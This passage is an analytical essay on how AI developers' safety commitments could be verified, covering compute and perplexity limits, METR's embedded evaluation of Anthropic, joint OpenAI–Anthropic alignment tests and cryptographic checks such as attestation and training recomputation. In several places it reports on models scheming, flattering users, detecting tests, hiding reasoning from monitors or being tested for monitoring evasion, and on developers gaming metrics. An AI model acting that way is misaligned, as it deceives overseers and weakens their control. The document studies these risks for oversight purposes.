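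In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had made the commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave points for conduct that each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security without disclosing it, but rivals can rely only on what a company has shown.

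The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Signatories promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. They were to publish their frameworks by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. METR counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 signatories still hadn't published one ten months after the deadline. The commitments named no consequence for missing it.

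In 2025, researchers at the French non-profit SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 documents would have scored 52%. The researchers graded the quality of the commitments, so a company could follow its framework fully and still score badly.

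Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind extended its framework that September to cover models that manipulate people or interfere with their operators' control. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its main commitment by dropping its promise to halt training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It also added regular public reports on risk, which make its conduct easier to see.

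California's law requires a large developer to publish and justify a material change to its framework within 30 days, but it doesn't forbid weakening the framework. An agreement between companies could go further, to keep a company from moving a threshold it is about to cross. For example, the agreement could say that a change takes effect only after 90 days' notice and never applies to a model already in training.

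The 2026 accord has four layers of control. The first is a company's own controls on its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is better than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it gives outsiders a continuing role in checking the controls.

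But the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, and the accord sets no common level of risk for those controls to achieve, so a company with modest aims could pass more easily than one with ambitious aims. The accord also states no penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

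The signatories agreed to develop shared standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Sam Altman has suggested a measure called perplexity could help them do so. Choosing what to measure is the hardest part of a commitment to limit AI capabilities, and Altman's proposal concerns that choice.

### Why limits on training compute wear out

A limit on training compute is easy to state. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and a verifier can estimate the amount from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second take about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations.

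Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations now will need about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. A company could therefore respect a fixed limit of 10^26 operations and still build much more capable models every year.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that relying on this threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In the online discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN says the figure covers all stages of training, and a reply points out that the company's strongest models could have used more, because the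 claim covers only "most" models.

Since June, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. But if efficiency grows sixfold a year, the gains would cancel out this tenfold cut in about 15 months. A threshold that fell sixfold every year from 10^26 would keep pace, but after three years it would be 4.6 × 10^23 and cover many small developers whose models are far behind the frontier.

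A company could instead commit to limiting the share of its compute that goes into making models more capable, including experiments as well as the final training run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, classify it and publish the totals. In their example, the limit cuts the share for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. They acknowledge that a company determined to cheat could get around basic logs, but argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

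Companies would then argue about which work counts. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. A limit set as a share of compute also allows more capabilities research as companies buy chips. If a company's total compute grows to 3.3 times its current size, 20% of the new total equals 66% of the old one.

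### Measuring capability by prediction

In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after this stage. If the model gives the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, or about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. The average over a long text is the pretraining loss. Perplexity is e raised to that average, so a lower value of either means better prediction.

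In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5 and argued for using loss to compare developers. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expects transformative new abilities when loss on OpenAI's test text falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. Loss has the advantages of summarising many abilities in one number and being measurable before the later stages of training begin.

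There may be little time to agree on such a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At that rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

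The companies would also have to measure loss in the same way. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. Both companies would also have to use the same text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party could supply it fairly easily.

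### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing his company's loss figures too. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

First, it misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The table gives figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

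| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so losses can only be meaningfully compared between models from the same company. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

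Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company could change how pretraining ends, or what the model learns to predict, without harming the finished product. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and try a little extra training to bring out hidden ability. A low capability score is harder to fake, because the company would have to make its product worse or deliberately misreport the result.

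The third objection is that a limit on pretraining might lead companies to train smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. If one of the thousands of reinforcement learning tasks rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training can strengthen that behaviour. Anthropic ran automated tests for misbehaviour on four models with similar training after pretraining. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where a lower score means less misbehaviour.

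That comparison is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to detect that it was being tested. There is also a risk in the other direction, because models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, and developers now rely on reading written reasoning to catch misconduct. The first objection is much better supported, and it is enough to rule out a limit based on loss alone.

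Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes ways to track this speedup, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

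Capability scores also have weaknesses. A developer gets the result only after it has built the model, and the score depends on how hard the testers try. In Kaplan's comparison with OpenAI, for example, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in the public one. If an agreement uses several measures, it must also specify what happens when their results conflict. A cautious rule would apply the obligation as soon as any measure crosses its threshold. That makes cheating harder, since a company would have to distort every measure, but it also produces more false alarms.

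Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite its flaws, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect serious cheating to be discovered and the standard to improve over time. Their assessment seems fair for a first agreement, but only if its members can amend it quickly.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company may be willing to accept a limit only if its rivals do. It can write that condition into the commitment: "We will stay within the limit for as long as the verifier confirms, every quarter, that A and B are doing so." The commitment then needs separate evidence, a verifier and a deadline for the rivals' conduct. OpenAI's 2025 clause on adjusting its safeguards also depends on rivals, but OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's model justifies the change.

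If every company promises to act only after the others do, none will act. One solution is for companies to leave signed commitments with a custodian, to take effect on the same day once enough companies have signed. Suppose A will join if at least one other company does, while B and C each require two others. All three can join together. But if C also requires D to join, and D refuses, C stays out. B then has only one possible partner, so it stays out too, and A's condition is no longer met. The custodian could privately ask each company for its minimum conditions and look for a group in which every member's conditions are met.

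A company can also make a commitment first, without conditions. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible practice attracts staff and customers until rivals copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives Anthropic's unilateral promise to admit embedded evaluators as an example. OpenAI has since made a similar promise, which is consistent with this idea, although its security incidents gave it another reason to do so. This approach works best for promises that a company can keep alone with little disadvantage.

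Other conditions concern the technology, such as the capability thresholds in safety frameworks. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, points out that such if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations. Pachocki's proposal also has this form, since developers would wait at the limit until monitoring improved. One of his example milestones is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Companies could easily disagree about whether a new method qualifies, and Larsen and colleagues note that he names no one to decide. A checkable version might require a monitor to catch at least 190 of 200 sabotage attempts that the verifier has planted, with false alarms on no more than 1% of ordinary tasks.

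### What to report before and during training

A verifier needs information from the planning stage onwards, because one who first hears about a model at its release can't enforce a limit on training it. Rivals need much less information, and details of a company's progress could help them or make them speed up.

| Stage | What the developer gives the verifier | What the other companies learn |
|---|---|---|
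| Before training | Planned compute, forecast loss and capability, and the safeguards that will be ready | Whether the plan is within the limit |
| During training | Loss and test results at agreed points, changes of plan, serious incidents | Whether reports arrived on time and the run is still within the limit |
| Close to a threshold | Full results, with access to the underlying logs | That a warning has begun, and what each company must now do |
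| Before use inside the company | Capability score, and results of tests on evading monitoring | Whether the developer may proceed |

The forecast matters because a developer that has spent months and a lot of money on a model will be reluctant to abandon it. Developers can make useful forecasts, since loss helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. If the model performs much better than forecast, the developer should have to submit a new plan before continuing.

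The last row covers models that the public never sees, which can be much more capable than released ones. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index in November 2026, compared with 179.4 for its best released model.

The warning also has to come early enough for the verifier to repeat the tests, settle any dispute and tell the other companies before the developer reaches the limit. Anthropic's best internal score rose by 4.5 points between September and November. If companies agreed on a limit of 190 and a warning at 186, a developer improving at that rate would go from the warning to the limit in less than two months.

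## Letting outside evaluators and rival developers inspect

A verifier who sees only a developer's reports has to accept the developer's choice of what to measure and send. Inspectors inside the company can compare those reports with the underlying records, ask engineers what a number means and look for problems that nobody reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised in September that Anthropic would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and urged governments to require the same of other frontier developers. The White House accord also calls for external auditors or evaluators, but how useful they are to a rival depends on the terms they work under.

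### The terms of an inspection

A company usually chooses its own evaluator. The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) include that an evaluator should understand how tests of frontier models can mislead, and should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money. Anthropic chose METR, the non-profit that compared safety frameworks, and also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. A rival that has to rely on the findings might want a say in this choice, for instance by approving a list of evaluators from which each company picks.

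The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that a six-person METR team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October and also gave the team desks and company computers.

Using company computers can help evaluators keep confidential files off their own networks, which attackers also target. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole a key to some public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May through a system METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident. An evaluator that inspects several rivals holds secrets from all of them, so a leak could do more damage than a leak from one company. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality,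 refers to unreleased models by codename, and tells only the researchers directly involved which developer they are working with (METR, 2026).

The two sides also have to agree on what the evaluators will examine. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* concentrates on three risks: that training has hidden the signs of worse misbehaviour, that AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught, and that AI is rapidly speeding up AI development. Assessing these risks can reveal a danger that no existing commitment covers, but it doesn't directly test whether a company has kept its commitments.

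Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks evaluators should first produce much more evidence about what companies do and how well it works. A developer that has signed a precise commitment could also ask evaluators to check whether it is keeping that commitment.

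The right to publish is as important as access. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the report under older terms. The reviewers saw only that report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, readers can't tell from the published reviews whether it has blocked others. Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

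A company can still hide a great deal through redaction unless the evaluator is allowed to say that something is missing and whether it matters. METR negotiated that right, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

Finally, the parties need to settle what happens after a bad finding. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review concluding that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of automated AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, but had no power to require it to act. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences. An agreement between developers could add a consequence, such as notifying the other members within 72 hours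 or barring the developer from using a model internally until it settles the dispute.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its most extensive inspection so far, METR examined how much AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who worked from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Nine of the eleven weeks came before Anthropic announced the October terms, so the assessment is an imperfect test of them.

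The team reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staffing, AI use and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the score had risen since October 2025 with how quickly it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year, for example, an acceleration of 1.9 means it now rises by 19.

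| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure with all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The news agency AP (2026) reported only that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in messier work.

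METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop development from accelerating further over the next year.

Access to unreleased models made it easier to tell how the pace of AI progress was changing. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump in progress followed by a return to the old rate. The scores of internal models make that explanation hard to defend.

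METR could also compare Anthropic's private and public statements. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. Anthropic described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

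The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold at about this level. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, though she did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

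In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What a rival could conclude

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

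A rival could therefore learn that outsiders with unusual access believed Anthropic was improving its models much faster than before. It could examine the benchmark analysis and see how much the answer changed with different methods, but it could not check the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a rival has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

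Outsiders can still draw inferences from the headline figure. Cotra reasons that if the pace of overall progress has doubled while compute has grown at its old rate, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. She assumes that researchers' work and compute for experiments contribute about equally to those improvements, which would make the speed-up in researchers' work the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Because good ideas also become harder to find, she suggests about ten times. If methods were improving only 1.4 times as fast, squaring would give about two, so her estimate depends heavily on figures that METR considers uncertain.

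The assessment would not settle every dispute under an agreement to limit the pace of development. Suppose Anthropic had promised to progress no more than 1.5 times as fast as in the earlier period. METR's best estimate would suggest a breach, but some of its alternative analyses would not. The parties would need to choose the method of analysis in advance and decide who gets the benefit of the doubt.

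Even a heavily redacted report could lead a rival to speed up, as in Ding's model of safety warnings. Anthropic had a safety reason as well as a commercial one for withholding details that could help rivals catch up.

Cotra's case for publishing evidence is strongest for safety methods. Companies find it difficult to share details of these methods privately, so engineers learn from competitors' papers how to monitor or train their own models. Published evidence also lets scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire overly friendly ones. She accepts that some redactions are necessary. For example, a developer could reveal how often its monitors catch misconduct without revealing how it trains its models.

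When evidence has to stay secret, members of an agreement could appoint a second evaluator to read the full report and state publicly whether it reaches the same conclusion. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Either approach would reduce reliance on METR's judgement without giving the evidence to competitors.

### Rivals testing each other

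Rival developers can also inspect each other's models. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. They tested whether a model would help with misuse, flatter users, sabotage work or try to preserve itself. They published their results simultaneously in August, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

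Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures, according to a summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse. They were more willing to help with harmful requests, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs or biological weapons. Claude models were more cautious, but often flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

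Results varied with the kind of test. VentureBeat lists o4-mini among the reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) that resisted jailbreaks, but it was relatively willing to help with misuse in Anthropic's tests. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, rates of scheming, meaning covert pursuit of a goal against the user's wishes, averaged below 25%, and reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates. The scenarios were deliberately extreme, so these rates don't predict how often a model would scheme in ordinary use.

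Competitors make useful testers because they have the expertise to find faults and little reason to overlook them, but they also have a reason to exaggerate them. Anthropic's favourable result for OpenAI's o3 is some evidence that Anthropic reported honestly. Publishing simultaneously also made it harder for either company to adjust its findings in response to the other's.

But the exercise covered only finished public models. Neither company looked at the other's training, unreleased models or security, so the exercise could not have verified a promise about any of them. Access could also be withdrawn. Each company temporarily gave the other a version with relaxed safety filters, and Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. A regular programme would need a contract that fixes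 the period of access and a neutral party to settle disputes.

### Independence, staff and authority

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators station inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September, before Anthropic announced its October terms. Gyges argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

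METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that similar ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars.

Gyges also traces indirect ties between METR and Anthropic through philanthropy. The main funders of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR grew out of and a RAND Corporation programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges acknowledges having no proof that Coefficient Giving intended that money for METR.

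METR is unlikely to depend on free tokens to survive, since METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. This addresses only part of the criticism, because the social ties remain and METR could still have indirect ties through its donors.

METR's conduct offers better evidence of its independence. In its May review, METR told Anthropic that a safety argument was inadequate, and in October it reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The November assessment is a weaker test because its main conclusion supported Amodei's public position. He had already argued in September that AI was drastically speeding up AI development.

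METR still relies on developers' goodwill for its deepest work. Of the 15 model evaluations it lists since 2023, 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all were of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). METR can test a released model without permission, but it needs permission to inspect a company such as Anthropic from the inside.

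A small team of outside evaluators can find breaches without watching everything a company does, if it can choose what to examine. This matters because, as Gyges points out, a team drawn from METR's roughly 35 employees can't watch a company of thousands. Suppose a company has 400 projects, 8 of which break an agreed rule, and six evaluators can examine 60 projects a quarter. If they choose at random from a complete list and recognise every breach they see, they have a 73% chance of finding at least one that quarter. If only one project breaks the rule, the chance is 15%.

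In the earlier two-company game, a 15% chance of detection each quarter was enough to deter cheating at d = 0.9, but d = 0.6 required a 67% chance. If the company chose which 60 projects were inspected, or left some projects off the list, even a much larger inspection team might find nothing.

The gap in authority is harder to close. The table compares METR's position with that of resident supervisors at large American banks.

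| | Bank supervisors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends them? | A government agency | METR, at Anthropic's invitation |
| Why can they see records? | The law requires the bank to provide them | Anthropic agreed to provide them |
| Who pays? | Public bodies, some of which charge banks compulsory fees | Donors; developers provide free tokens |
| What can they publish? | Usually nothing about an individual bank's examination | Their risk analysis, with limits on confidential details |
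| What can they do about a bad finding? | Order changes, impose fines or seek to remove managers | Criticise the company publicly |

METR's findings are more public than a bank examiner's, so rivals can better judge whether a company keeps its promises. Anthropic would also attract attention if it expelled METR after a critical report. But embarrassment is a weak deterrent for a company that believes a few more months of secret progress would give it a decisive lead.

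Legal authority doesn't guarantee action either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors found problems but didn't do enough to make the bank fix them. Embedded evaluators could fail in the same way, by writing accurate reports that nobody has to act on.

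Developers could adopt some features of bank supervision before any law requires them. They could pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators, so that no company chooses or pays its own. They could also copy an American rule under which senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving the job before working for a bank they supervised. Technical proofs of some facts could reduce the need to trust an evaluator.

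### Signs of a captured or starved inspection

An evaluator is captured if it protects the company it inspects, and starved if it lacks the access, time or staff to find problems. A rival can check for capture by asking for the evaluator's draft as well as the final report. Corrections of fact are normal, but a conclusion that becomes milder after the company's comments needs an explanation. METR made this comparison possible for its May review by publishing both versions. Rivals should also be suspicious if a company replaces its evaluator after a critical report or often hires the people who inspected it.

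A log of requests makes it easier to see when a company is withholding or delaying information. It should list what the evaluators asked for, what the company refused and how long each answer took. If evaluators spend four weeks of an eleven-week inspection waiting for data, they have lost more than a third of their time. The log should also record who chose the projects, interviews and files, because evaluators can learn enough from fifteen interviews if they picked the people, but much less if the company did.

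The share of a report's main conclusions that an outsider can check from published evidence is a better measure than the amount of redaction alone. If that share falls while the evaluator's access stays the same, the company may be using confidentiality to avoid criticism. The amount of redaction also depends on how much confidential material the evaluator saw. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review and most of the key evidence in November, but METR saw far more such material in November.

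Two teams can also inspect the same records separately to estimate how many breaches both missed. Suppose one finds 12 breaches, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. If each team's chance of finding a breach doesn't depend on whether the other found it, the total is about 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so they have probably missed only one. If 3 breaches appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 40, and the teams have found 19. The next inspection would then need more people, more time or better access.

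## Checking claims about models and training by computation

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, so rivals who read the November assessment had to trust METR on much of it. For a few narrow claims, a developer can supply evidence that a rival can check by computation without seeing the model. Three such claims would be useful in almost any agreement between developers: that the model in use is the one an evaluator tested, that training used the declared code and data, and that a given answer came from a given model.

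### Hashes, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic hash, the kind of short fingerprint that companies can exchange to compare prompts, also works on a file as large as a model. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to the file. A developer that publishes the hash of its model therefore commits itself to that exact model without revealing it. If it later shows an inspector a different file, that file's hash won't match the published one.

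A hash only hides data that nobody can guess. If a developer publishes the hash of a yes-or-no answer, a rival can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Attaching a long random number to the answer before hashing it prevents this. A developer can also combine thousands of hashes into one by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one is left. With 10,000 files, the developer can later reveal any one of them and prove that it belongs to the set by providing about 14 other hashes.

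In attestation, secure hardware signs a statement about which program and data it is running. A published hash doesn't show this. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a program loads, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with the key, and a verifier checks the signature against a public key from the manufacturer. Anyone who extracts the secret key can sign false statements.

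A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets a verifier check that a calculation gives a stated result, without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. Producing one needs no special hardware. In one common design, the developer's computer writes out every step of the calculation and encodes the steps so that a single false one would cause errors in a large part of the encoding. It commits to the encoding with hashes, then reveals a few randomly chosen places, which is enough to expose an error. The hashes determine which places are revealed, so the developer can't pick convenient ones. Random numbers mixed into the encoding keep those places from revealing anything useful about the secret numbers.

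### Matching the model in use to the tested model

Suppose an agreement lets a developer use a model only after an outside evaluator has tested it. A dishonest developer could give the evaluator a well-behaved model and run a more dangerous one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how secure hardware could prevent this. The evaluator runs the tests on a machine that attests to the hash of the model it has loaded. Every server that later runs the model for staff or customers does the same, and the verifier compares the hashes.

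The verifier learns whether the hashes match and, over time, how often the developer changes its model. Even a tiny update changes the hash, so the agreement has to specify which updates need a new test. The hash should cover the filters, hidden instructions and tools around the model as well as its weights. Otherwise a developer could pass the tests with a filter on and then remove it without changing the hash.

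Companies already use attestation for other purposes. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Google's Private AI Compute service gives a server credentials only after checking its attestation. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools that allow data to be decrypted only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy. Signing a hash takes very little computing, so the main expense is secure chips and the software to use them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) warns that developers may have to replace insecure chips.

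Attestation is harder to use against the developer itself, because the developer owns the machines and can open them up. As noze points out, the security model for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government. The verifier also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be difficult if the manufacturer and the developer are in the same country and the verifier is not.

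### Checking how a developer trained a model

A developer might promise not to train on certain biological data, or to stay within a limit on compute. A verifier can test such a promise by recomputation, which means running part of a declared computation again to see whether it gives the declared result. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, designed a version for scientists who check each other's models. Developers could follow the same steps:

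1. Before training, the developer commits to its code, data and settings.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the training program's internal state. These divide the run into segments. The developer regularly publishes a combined hash of the latest checkpoints.
3. The verifier picks segments using a random number that didn't exist when the developer published the hash.
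4. For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the training steps on the same data and compares the result with the saved end point.

Suppose a developer logs a run in 10,000 segments of equal size, and 100 of them (1%) are false, meaning that the declared code and data don't lead from the starting checkpoint to the ending checkpoint. If the verifier reruns 300 segments at random, the chance that none of them is false is about 0.99^300, or 5%. So the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching the fraud, using 3% of the run's compute. That chance is much lower if fewer segments are false.

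| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 random reruns find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |

For a 95% chance of finding a single false segment, the verifier would have to rerun 9,500 segments. In the earlier two-company game with d = 0.9, deterring a breach took at least an 11% chance of detection per quarter. If the verifier checks one run each quarter, rerunning 300 segments would be enough to deter a developer that needs to falsify ten segments, but not a developer that needs to falsify only one.

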